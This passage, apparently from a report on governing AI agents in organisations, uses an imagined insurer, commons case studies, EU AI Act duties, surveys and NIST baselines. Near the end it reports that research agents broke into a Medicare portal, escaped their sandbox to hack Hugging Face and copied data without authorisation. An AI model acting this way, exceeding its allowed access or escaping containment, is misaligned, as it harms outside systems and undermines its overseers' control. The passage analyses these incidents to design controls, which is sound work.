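On average, 12 of those 15 go unnoticed unless the owner's search finds them. The total also varies widely, with about an 11% chance that the agent commits at least 25 violations by the third detection.

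A fisher who broke a rule once a week would reach suspension in about 15 weeks, with time to think after each warning. An agent that sends a wrong letter every ten seconds would reach it in two and a half minutes, probably before its owner had read the first warning. That assumes reviewers see each detected violation at once. If they check the log only once a week, the agent could send about 60,000 wrong letters before they suspend it.

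The ladder also treats repetition as a sign of bad intent. Fifteen identical letters from one faulty template are a single mistake repeated by software, and the owner may have had no chance to correct it. The office should count separate causes when it judges the owner, and individual actions when it decides whether to stop the agent. An owner whose one faulty template produces 300 wrong letters needs to fix the template, while an owner who causes three unrelated incidents in a month probably needs closer supervision.

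Suspending the agent sooner or detecting a larger share of its violations reduces the number it commits before suspension. The table gives the expected number, assuming that each violation is equally likely to be detected and that suspension takes effect immediately.

| Share of violations detected | Suspension at the third detection | Suspension at the first detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 20 |
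| 1 in 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 in 2 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 3 | 1 |

A gentler remedy is to change the permission for that action from "allow" to "ask" after the first detection, until the owner has fixed the cause. The agent can continue its other work, and a person sees each further attempt. Software should make this change automatically, within seconds, because a reviewer who has to email the risk office first will be too slow. The owner would still go through the graduated sanctions at a human pace, with warnings and a fair chance to improve.

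### When one violation is too many

Whether graduated sanctions are affordable for the insurer depends on the cost of each violation. If a wrong claim status costs $10 to correct, 15 of them cost $150, which may well be less than the cost of suspending a useful agent and making customers wait. If sending a medical record to the wrong person costs $50,000 in compensation and legal work, 15 breaches cost $750,000. Suspending the agent at the first detection still leaves an expected five breaches, costing $250,000. Even with perfect detection, one breach occurs before the suspension, and no penalty can undo it.

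For such actions, the insurer needs a central limit that blocks the attempt. In the simulated towns where software refused every criminal action, agents made 124 attempts across eight simulations and committed no crimes. The design almost guarantees that result, which is why such a limit is useful here. It works whether or not the threat of a penalty would deter Anchor.

Software can't check for some irreversible harms, such as a misleading letter that leads a customer to cancel other insurance. In these cases, the office should suspend the agent's permission to write to customers at the first credible report, before establishing who was at fault. Some suspensions will be mistakes, so the owner needs a quick way to appeal, and someone has to take over the letters in the meantime.

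Graduated penalties for the owner remain useful even when a central limit blocks the agent's action. The software can log every blocked attempt, and a blocked attempt does no harm, so the risk office can wait to see whether it happens again. Anchor made 109 of the 124 blocked attempts, which clearly pointed to its instructions as the problem. If one claims agent keeps trying to send medical records outside the company, the risk office can start by asking its owner a friendly question.

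## How conflicts between layers are settled

The owner may have a good answer. Suppose the claims agent has been trying to send medical reports to an independent doctor the insurer hired to assess a disputed injury. The doctor needs the reports, the customer has agreed, and claims handlers have sent such reports by hand for years. The software correctly enforced the central limit on medical records, but it can't determine whether the limit should cover this doctor.

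### Four conflicts at the insurer

A combining rule always produces a decision, even when people disagree about what the rules should be. The source of that disagreement determines who can resolve it.

| Conflict | At the insurer | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A central limit blocks legitimate local work | Claims agents can't send reports to an independent doctor | Someone outside both claims and the risk office |
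| One unit's agent acts in another unit's systems | A marketing agent corrects addresses in the claims database | The risk office |
| A central change breaks local rules | The company adopts a new mail tool, but local overrides still name the old one | The risk office can repair the rules, but someone else should hear complaints about the change |
| Outside law binds every layer | Marketing wants its email agent to quote prices for life insurance | Nobody inside the company |

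The marketing department thinks its agent is helping when it corrects an address. The claims department bans its own agents from changing an address while a payment is pending, because a fraudster could use the change to divert the money, but the ban doesn't mention marketing's agents. A sensible starting rule is that an agent in another unit's system must follow that unit's rules as well as its own unit's. But claims could then keep marketing away from data that the whole company needs, so marketing has to be able to challenge the restriction.

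Under the new mail tool, Marketing's "allow" rule no longer matches anything, so its agents go back to asking for approval, and by noon 3,000 emails are waiting. Marketing complains at once. Claims' "deny" rule has also stopped matching, so its agents can now email customers whenever someone approves a request. Nobody complains about that because no work has stopped. Before it changes a tool or a default, the risk office should run the existing local rules against the new version and list every decision that would change.

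### A ban that villagers ignored

At Dhulikhel, a forest in Nepal, the municipality banned all harvesting, and villagers had no way to challenge the ban even though it blocked their ordinary work. Gautam and Shivakoti, in *Conditions for Successful Local Collective Action in Forestry*, found during fieldwork in 2001 that the ban conflicted with village custom and with national law, which only required a permit from the district forest officer. About 80% of the nearly 1,300 households that used the forest were in the town, whose residents wanted to protect the water supply and the scenery, while the villagers needed firewood and fodder.

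The villagers ignored the ban and took what they could. They didn't report one another, because they didn't recognize the municipality's authority and thought most violations too minor to matter. The municipality's guards patrolled regularly, but they could only give warnings or seize what people had collected. The district forest officer hadn't punished anyone there in ten years. Of the 40 plots the researchers sampled, five had no trees. The ban was probably stricter than it needed to be, since a user group was successfully managing similar adjoining forest for several uses.

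In the same district, the 264 households that used the Jyalachitti forest wrote their own rules, subject to the district forest officer's approval. A committee settled small disputes about harvests, and an assembly of all users dealt with harder ones. The district forest office helped with conflicts from outside the group. The users could also go to court, but had never needed to. Jyalachitti was open grazing land with a few trees in 1960. By 2001 it had 491 trees per hectare, compared with 403 at Dhulikhel.

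The ways of settling disputes don't fully explain the difference between Jyalachitti and Dhulikhel. Most of Jyalachitti's users were subsistence farmers who wanted much the same things from their forest, so they had less to argue about. A new main road had also damaged Dhulikhel, and the road builders probably took firewood there.

### A fishery whose rules had no backing

At Puerto Peñasco, on Mexico's Gulf of California coast, local fishing rules eventually failed because higher authorities did too little. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes a cooperative of 22 commercial divers who closed about 30% of their fishing grounds in 2002 so that scallops and snails could recover. The divers enforced the closure mainly through peer pressure and embarrassment at meetings. Over the next two years, the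 researchers confirmed only 13 cases of poaching in at least 2,000 fishing trips, and the density of young scallops in the coastal reserves rose by up to 41%.

News of the recovery reached divers more than 300 kilometres away, who began fishing at the cooperative's island reserve in 2004. The government had never formally recognized the reserves, so the cooperative had no right to expel the newcomers. The navy and the local fisheries office had helped with patrols, but only because officials got on well with the cooperative's divers. By 2004 the fisheries office had a new chief and the help had stopped.

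Some members of the cooperative decided to fish at the island before the outsiders took everything. Shellfish numbers there halved in a month. Members who usually worked closer to shore then fished in the coastal reserves, although no outsiders had come there. In less than two months, every member had broken the cooperative's own rules. The friendships that had once discouraged cheating now made people unwilling to accuse anyone. Only one of the next six meetings had enough members to make decisions.

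In 2006 the Mexican government gave the cooperative the exclusive right to harvest rock scallops in the area, under an approved plan with closures and catch limits. The divers started monitoring again, and their meetings regularly reached a quorum.

Cudney-Bueno and Basurto can't separate the effects of the lack of legal recognition, the new officials and the outsiders, because all three came at the same time. The revival after 2006 is the best evidence that recognition mattered. But that evidence comes from a local conservation group's report, and an exclusive right to valuable shellfish would encourage cooperation in any case.

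The risk office would repeat Dhulikhel's mistake if it banned something the claims department needed and gave the department nowhere to object. It would repeat the Mexican government's mistake if it let the claims department write a rule for the claims database and then did nothing when marketing's agents ignored it. The claims department can't penalize marketing, and claims staff may stop following the rule once they see that marketing doesn't. Higher authorities also did too little in Dhulikhel. The district forest office had legal authority over the forest but left the municipality in control, so nobody with power over both sides ever ruled on the dispute.

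### From a request to a better rule

Neither case tested a formal procedure for exceptions, but together they suggest what one needs. For the medical reports, it could work like this:

1. Claims submits a request that names the rule, the agent, the action and the cost of doing without it.
2. Within a day, a duty manager makes a temporary ruling.
3. Within ten working days, someone outside both claims and the risk office makes the decision.
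4. That person writes down the reason where every unit can read it.
5. Any exception ends after 90 days unless claims makes a new request.
6. After three similar exceptions in six months, the risk office revises the general rule or explains in writing why it won't.

The temporary ruling should depend on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let q be the chance that the final decision will favour claims, W the cost of waiting if it does, and H the expected harm from allowing the action if it doesn't. Allowing the action in the meantime makes sense when

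qW > (1 − q)H

Suppose q is 0.9, W is $2,000 and H is $30,000. The left side is $1,800 and the right side is $3,000, so the ban should stay even though claims will probably win. If claims narrows its request to one named doctor and has a person approve each report, H drops to $5,000. The right side then falls to $500, and the manager can allow the request. These figures are guesses, as they would be in a real company, but they show why a manager should approve a narrow request more quickly.

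Marketing's agent could put its corrections to the disputed addresses in a queue for the claims unit to check, so the manager wouldn't have to choose between the two units. This would prevent harm without losing the agent's work.

Who should make the final decision depends on who is arguing. The head of risk can judge between marketing and claims, but not between claims and the risk office. The insurer could send disputes involving the risk office to a panel with a software manager, a company lawyer and the data protection officer. Managers on the panel may trade favours, since the software team will want its own exception one day, and customers could bear the risk. The data protection officer should therefore be able to block any exception that exposes customers to irreversible harm.

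If the panel sides with claims, the risk office still has to enter the exception, because a local setting can't exceed a central limit. The panel's decision should set a deadline, or the office could block the exception by delaying.

Written decisions can last a long time. According to Cox and colleagues, irrigation communities in New Mexico still share water under agreements reached in local courts more than a century ago. By contrast, Puerto Peñasco's divers relied only on the goodwill of particular officials. If the head of risk tells the claims department over lunch that the doctor is fine, the next head of risk may not know why the agent has that permission.

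Repeated exceptions often show that the general rule lacks a condition. Some irrigation communities have written such conditions into their rules. In New Mexico's Taos Valley, farmers normally receive water in proportion to the land they own, but in a shortage everyone gets enough to survive, so nobody has to request an exception for each drought. Similarly, the insurer's revised limit might let an agent send a report to a doctor on an approved list once a person has checked the report.

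Sometimes the work should change instead. If the doctor could read the report on the insurer's website, the agent wouldn't need to send it.

### How the procedure fails

A slow appeal encourages people to ignore the rule. Suppose the claims unit has to send 15 medical reports a week by hand while it waits for a ruling, and each takes 20 minutes, or five hours a week. The unit would spend two hours on this work if the ruling took two working days, but 30 hours if it took six weeks. A handler under pressure might use a private chatbot account instead. At Dhulikhel, where villagers had no way to appeal, ignoring the ban became normal.

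Delay can also make a dispute harder to settle. Cox and colleagues describe a conflict between traditional fishing communities and newcomers at Chilika Lake in India that ended in the shooting of four people in 1999. The government mediated afterwards, but its mediation had not yet proved workable. An argument over an email domain won't turn violent, but two units that have sabotaged each other's campaigns will be less willing to compromise.

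The company also has to decide what happens if a deadline passes without a decision. Automatic approval will let dangerous exceptions through when the panel is overworked, and the risk office has little reason to hurry if the default is denial. A better default is to keep the temporary ruling and send the case to a senior executive, who will probably ask why it wasn't settled on time.

Exceptions that never end do their damage more gradually. If the insurer grants five a week and each lasts 90 days, about 5 × 90/7 ≈ 64 are open at any time. If it renews a share r of them whenever they expire, the long-run number is

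64/(1 − r)

Renewing half of the exceptions gives about 130, and renewing nine in ten gives about 640. With that many, nobody can learn what the insurer's agents may do from the central limits alone. An end date helps only if renewal takes some effort. The office could require fresh evidence that the unit still needs an exception, and have software cancel any exception that no agent has used for a month.

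An exception can become permanent without anyone granting it. National law put Dhulikhel's forest under the district forest office, but the office had informally accepted the municipality's control and left the forest alone for years. The same would happen at the insurer if an auditor noticed a forbidden permission, assumed that somebody had approved it and left it in place.

A centre that decides disputes over its own rules will tend to refuse too many exceptions. Senior managers will blame the risk office for a privacy breach, but they are unlikely to blame it for a claim that took three extra days. The office will tend to be too lenient when it wants an exception for itself, such as letting its audit agents read medical reports. The insurer could have an outsider re-examine a sample of the office's decisions, including those on its own requests. If the outsider would have reversed 8 of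 20 refusals, the office is probably too strict.

### Duties that no local rule can waive

Nobody at the insurer can grant an exception to the law. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The deployer is the insurer as a whole, so a rule that the marketing department wrote for itself doesn't excuse the insurer for breaching the Act.

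Some of the EU AI Act already applies. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces, so a local override could not let a claims manager use an agent to rate handlers' moods. Most transparency duties have applied since August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The rules for high-risk uses will apply later because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

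| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, including emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

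The list of high-risk uses also includes assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Claims handling isn't on the list, so the insurer's lawyers would have to examine what each agent does. Marketing's plan to quote life insurance prices is more clearly a problem. Under the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published with the changes marked, a company that changes an ordinary AI system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider. From December 2027, one marketing team could subject the whole insurer to a provider's heavier duties by giving its email agent this task. The centre should limit such changes of purpose, however much marketing knows about its campaigns.

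Even a company that only deploys a high-risk system has duties that restrict local rules:

- The people who oversee the system must have the competence, training and authority to do so. A local reviewer who can spot a bad price but can't stop the agent is not enough.
- If the company has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A temporary ruling can't keep the system running while two units argue.
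- The company must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so a unit can't shorten that period to save storage. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.
- Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they use the system at work. The company must also tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.
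- Before using AI to price life or health insurance, the company must assess the effects on people's rights and notify the authority of the results. If a unit later uses the system more often or on different customers, the company has to update the assessment, so the centre needs to hear about the change.

A high-risk system in use before December 2027 is exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly after that. A local modification could therefore bring an old system under the law.

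Insurance law adds its own duties. In August 2025 the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on how existing law applies to AI, covering matters such as record-keeping, fairness and human oversight (EIOPA, 2025). In a note on that opinion, the Actuarial Association of Europe stresses that insurers remain responsible for AI systems they buy from others, and it makes no exception for systems whose inner workings the supplier keeps secret (AAE, 2025).

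In the United States, the rules increasingly vary by state. Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, reports that states are passing AI rules despite a warning from President Trump, while Congress has stalled. Some of these rules cover health coverage decisions, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and would require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (4 December 2026). An insurer that operates in several states may need central limits that vary with the state where the customer lives.

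The law leaves more room for local rules than a cautious risk office might admit. The AI Act expressly preserves a deployer's freedom to organize its own resources when it sets up human oversight, so the claims and marketing departments can have different reviewers and procedures. If the risk office refuses a request from the claims department on legal grounds, it should have to cite the provision. The claims department can't appeal against the provision, but it can ask a lawyer outside the risk office to check the office's interpretation.

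## What organizations have done and what followed

Many companies haven't decided who is in charge of their AI agents, let alone which layer should write which rule. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 describe how companies divide that authority, but most respondents were judging their own organizations, and several of the sponsors sell AI or advice about it.

### Who is in charge

IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, which recruits executives, asked 514 heads of security who held primary accountability for AI governance (Hinton, 2026, *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*).

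| Company's yearly revenue | Security heads asked | Head of security is accountable | Chief information officer is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

At the largest companies, respondents most often named a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%, or about 16 people). That was only three more than named the chief information officer, so another sample could easily reverse the order.

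Between 15% and 19% of the security heads, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. The headline's claim that no executive owns AI governance goes further than this finding. A company where a committee sets the central limits and department heads answer for everything else also has no single accountable executive, and this may be a sensible arrangement. An agent with no owner is more worrying. When agents built with one of Microsoft's tools have no owner, administrators can transfer them in bulk to the previous owner's manager, who may never have used them.

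Between April and June 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). While 73% said their organization had identified which decisions need human oversight, only 61% said that decision rights over AI were clear and consistently applied. So at least 12% reported that their organization had identified these decisions but did not report clear and consistently applied decision rights.

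Three-quarters of the executives said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. That figure doesn't separate needless delays, such as a month in a queue, from useful ones, such as an hour's check that keeps a medical record inside the company.

How much freedom agents have is also unclear. In IBM's survey of heads of AI, 48% said agents could start and finish tasks that span several workflows. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports more cautious answers from a survey of 500 enterprises by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The surveys could both be right, because an agent can follow a simple script through several systems, but heads of AI may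 also see more progress than their colleagues do.

Few survey respondents seem satisfied with their organizations' AI controls. Only 21% of the 3,235 IT and business leaders surveyed by the consultancy Deloitte, all directly involved in their organizations' AI programs across 24 countries, reported a mature governance model for agents. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). These numbers are less alarming than they look, since companies can mean different things by "mature" and a single harmless out-of-scope action is enough to put a company in the 65%.

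### The closest thing to a comparison

No study seems to have compared the results of central, local and nested rule-making for AI agents. The nearest is *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), for which the IBM Institute for Business Value, working with the Dubai Future Foundation and Oxford Economics, surveyed more than 600 chief AI officers in early 2025. Organizations with a centralized or "hub-and-spoke" model reported a 36% higher return on AI spending than those with a decentralized one. Hub-and-spoke is the closest of IBM's categories to nested rule-making because a central team works with teams in the units.

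IBM combined it with the centralized model, so the 36% average doesn't show which of the two had the higher return. If equal numbers of organizations used each, one model's return could have been 62% higher than the decentralized model's and the other's only 10% higher.

IBM also argues that organizations become more centralized as they expand their use of AI. Of the organizations with a pilot in just one function, 40% were decentralized, compared with 10% of those that had spread AI across functions and units. The shares using hub-and-spoke were 27% and 40%, respectively. But the survey questioned each organization only once, so it doesn't show whether any of them changed. The published shares for the pilot group also add up to 104%, which is more than rounding can explain.

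Even if the 36% is accurate, the central model may not have caused it. A company whose AI projects do well has more to gain from setting up a central office. Return on spending is also a poor measure of safety, because marketing agents that mislead customers may well raise it.

IBM claimed in June 2026 that organizations that build control into their AI systems deploy 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance (Athens CEO, *New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap*, 2026). A company can check five agents by hand but probably not 80, so having many agents may be the reason for the built-in controls.

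A better study would randomly assign teams to a fixed central rule, full discretion, or local overrides within central limits, and then count incidents. It would have to be large. Suppose a share p₁ of teams has an incident under one arrangement and p₂ under another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

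teams. Detecting a drop from 10% to 5% takes about 430 teams per group, which rules out most companies. Minor violations are more common, and a drop from 50% to 30% would take only about 90. The teams also couldn't share an email domain, or spam from one group would block letters from another.

### What named organizations do

*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes a report by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, based on confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organizations. Interviews offer more detail than surveys, but they also rely on what executives choose to tell. Some of these organizations still reviewed AI projects with procedures designed for six-month IT programs. When approval for a two-week experiment took a month, some teams stopped asking for it.

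AWS sells computing services for such experiments, so it gains from quicker approval. Amazon's own dispute with its engineers over Claude Code led the company to relax its central rule. Press reports don't show whether the engineers then wrote better software or caused more incidents.

The Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts projects before they start. Its chief data officer, Rafael Cavalcanti, built a classification tree with three questions:

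- Does the project involve personal data?
- Does it run live or in batches?
- Must a person stay in the loop?

Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, few enough for a central office to write the controls in advance. That should be much faster than reviewing each project separately.

The tree and its controls are set centrally, while each team presumably designs its own projects. If the team also answers the questions, it has a reason to choose answers that lead to lighter controls. The questions also leave out volume, so a marketing agent could get the same rating for sending 50 emails as for sending 50,000. Markovic doesn't say who at Bradesco can grant exceptions and gives no figures on incidents or delays.

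Boston University provides AI systems centrally, but some staff and students in effect grant themselves exceptions by using others. Its chief information officer, Chris Sedore, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of people there use AI at least weekly, with "some of it going rogue". The estimate doesn't show whether the unapproved use did any harm.

At Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, a doctor assumed an AI project meant leadership was reading his messages. It wasn't, but staff took a year to trust that the system identified patterns across the organization and did not examine personal content. A central limit on what managers may see could also help with monitoring agents, though staff may take a long time to trust it.

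Australia's health department is closer to nested rule-making. The Digital Transformation Agency sets AI policy for the whole government, and the department's statement commits it to assessing and managing the risks of its own uses. ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, found the same wording in another agency's statement. Agencies can sensibly share a procedure, but copied text is weak evidence that each one exercises its own judgement. The department's statement covers AI in general rather than agents specifically, and it doesn't report results.

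Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority prefers central control. Its chief AI officer, Mohammed AlMudharreb, told IBM that "without it there is no clear ownership". His worry is reasonable, given how many security heads couldn't name one accountable executive. A register naming an owner for each agent would also address that worry, without moving every decision to the centre.

### A baseline that each agency adapts

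US federal agencies have followed a form of nested rule-making for computer security since long before AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls and, in *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), three starting selections from it. An agency adapts one of them to each system:

1. It rates the harm that would follow if the system's information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high.
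2. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. The low baseline has about 150 controls and the high one about 370.
3. The agency tailors the baseline. It can remove controls that don't apply, replace one with another that gives comparable protection, and add more.
4. It records its reasons, and a senior official in the agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system run.

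Many controls also have blanks for the agency to fill in. One requires a limit on failed logins but lets the agency choose the number of attempts and the time period. An insurer could write a rule for its AI agents the same way. The risk office would require a person to check a sample after a certain number of changes to customer records, and each unit would propose the number.

A baseline is therefore a central default, and agencies have an unusually strong duty to explain any departure from it. NIST doesn't accept convenience as a reason to remove a control. The agency's own official, not NIST, grants exceptions, because that official knows the system and answers for the risk. This official resembles the insurer's duty manager more than its risk office, but has much more authority than the duty manager.

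Organizations can also use an overlay between the baseline and the single system. An overlay is a set of changes to the baseline for one kind of technology or work, which many organizations can reuse instead of each working out the same changes alone. In August 2025 NIST proposed *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, with separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. At the insurer, claims and marketing could share an overlay for agents that write to customers, then set their own numbers.

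Agents don't fit the ratings well, because the ratings concern the loss of a system's own information and services. An agent's test environment that contains nothing valuable would get a low rating and the low baseline, which doesn't include the control on least privilege. But if the agent can reach the internet, it could still damage someone else's system. An overlay for agents could add that control.

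The arrangement has lasted, which suggests that large organizations can run it. It is much harder to say whether it makes agencies safer than one fixed list would, because the same requirements apply across the civilian federal government and there is no obvious comparison group.

### One policy system or many teams

In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) argue for a single policy system. Companies now split control of agents among identity systems, filters on a model's text, approval procedures and audit tools. Staff have to write the same rule in several places, and the copies may not match.

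Their proposed "policy kernel" would intercept every significant step, including tool calls and messages between agents. It first translates each step into a standard request p, which contains who is acting, the action, the resource, the context and some technical details. It then applies the company's policies Π:

Eval(p, Π) = (d, Γ)

The decision d is allow, ask or deny. Γ is a list of further duties, such as writing a log entry or removing personal data.

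Raghav and colleagues all work at SuperAgentX AI, which would presumably benefit if companies adopted their design. They present an architecture and a way to benchmark it, not evidence that companies with one policy system have fewer incidents.

The argument about copies is still a good one. Suppose the insurer keeps a rule in 12 places and staff make each update correctly 98% of the time. The chance that all 12 are right is

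0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

so about one update in five leaves at least one faulty copy. With a single copy that covers all 12 places, only one update in fifty goes wrong, but the mistake then applies everywhere. The expected number of places with a faulty rule is the same in both cases, at 12 × 0.02 = 0.24. The single system has fewer failures and makes them easier to find and fix, while separate copies limit how far each failure spreads. For rules that prevent rare disasters, the insurer might want a second, independent check.

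The translation step could also cause failures everywhere at once. If the kernel records a medical report as an ordinary attachment, no rule on medical records will apply to it.

This argument doesn't require a single office to write the rules. The claims and marketing departments could write local overrides that the same software stores and applies. The paper's case is mainly for central enforcement, which nested rule-making also needs.

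GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* recommends custom agents at the enterprise level for control and compliance, and at lower levels so that teams can build what they need. This reason for local choice is plausible, but GitHub gives no figures on whether teams' own agents do better work or cause more trouble. GitHub also sells the Copilot agents, so it earns more when more teams use them.

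GitHub's *Delegate AI controls management to members of your enterprise* describes another way to share authority, in which enterprise owners let selected members or teams manage AI settings without making them owners. This spreads the centre's work and power across more people, but the role covers the whole enterprise's AI settings, so each department has no more discretion over its own agents than before. If the insurer gave the role to someone in marketing, that person could also change the rules for claims.

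GitHub's owner, Microsoft, also has an interest in central control, though it can sell tools for either approach. IDC's *The Chief AI Officer* (2026), which Microsoft sponsored, describes organizations moving towards centralized oversight as agents spread. The supporting survey of 894 respondents in August 2025 covered plans for the coming year, so it can't show whether the oversight worked.

Deloitte recommends letting departments build low-risk agents on platforms they already use, as long as the agents stay within one platform and use only its data. High-risk agents and those that cross several systems would run on a central platform. This division roughly matches which agents could affect other departments, and it gives staff a simple test. But a low-risk agent can become high-risk when somebody adds a tool, and the department may not want to report the change. Deloitte also advises companies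 on such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation.

### The Medicare breach and other incidents

The best-documented recent incidents happened in AI developers' own training and testing, not in ordinary departments. They still show which kinds of rule could have stopped a capable agent.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics. Anyone could run commands on the portal's server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the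 agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and now supplies saved copies of web pages (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A central limit like this would almost certainly have prevented the breach, because the agent couldn't have sent the server anything. The research team could have made the same rule but had little reason to, because live pages are useful for research and the risk fell on an Australian agency with no say in the team's work.

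An ordinary permission setting for the web tool would have been less reliable, because "allow" would have let the attack through and "ask" would have depended on a reviewer noticing one dangerous request among many harmless ones. Some central protections also didn't cover the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. An insurer could make the same mistake by setting strict limits for agents that deal with customers and forgetting a test agent with internet access.

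OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but didn't notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. It sent the notice to an email address for tips from the public, and staff took almost 36 hours to begin dealing with it. OpenAI apologized for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had delayed the notice because it wanted to give a full account. A central rule requiring notice within three days of discovery wouldn't have stopped the agent, but it would have let the agency start fixing the flaw almost four weeks earlier.

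In July, another OpenAI agent escaped its controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The environment was already a central limit. Neither a local rule nor another central rule that relied on the same barrier would have prevented this. OpenAI needed stronger isolation, or monitoring that could stop the agent in time.

OpenAI discovered the June breach only when it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face attack. If someone had noticed the first breach at the time, the company could have cut off live internet access weeks before the second breach. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff, though outsiders can't easily test that.

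A milder incident is a better candidate for a local rule. Smalley and Greig report that over the summer OpenAI's agents also copied publicly accessible data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission without authorization from their trainers. The people who set a research task know which sources it needs and could have listed them for the agent. A central ban on copying public data would block a lot of useful work and prevent very little harm. At the insurer, marketing could keep its own list of websites for research on competitors, while the risk office limits what any agent may send to those sites.
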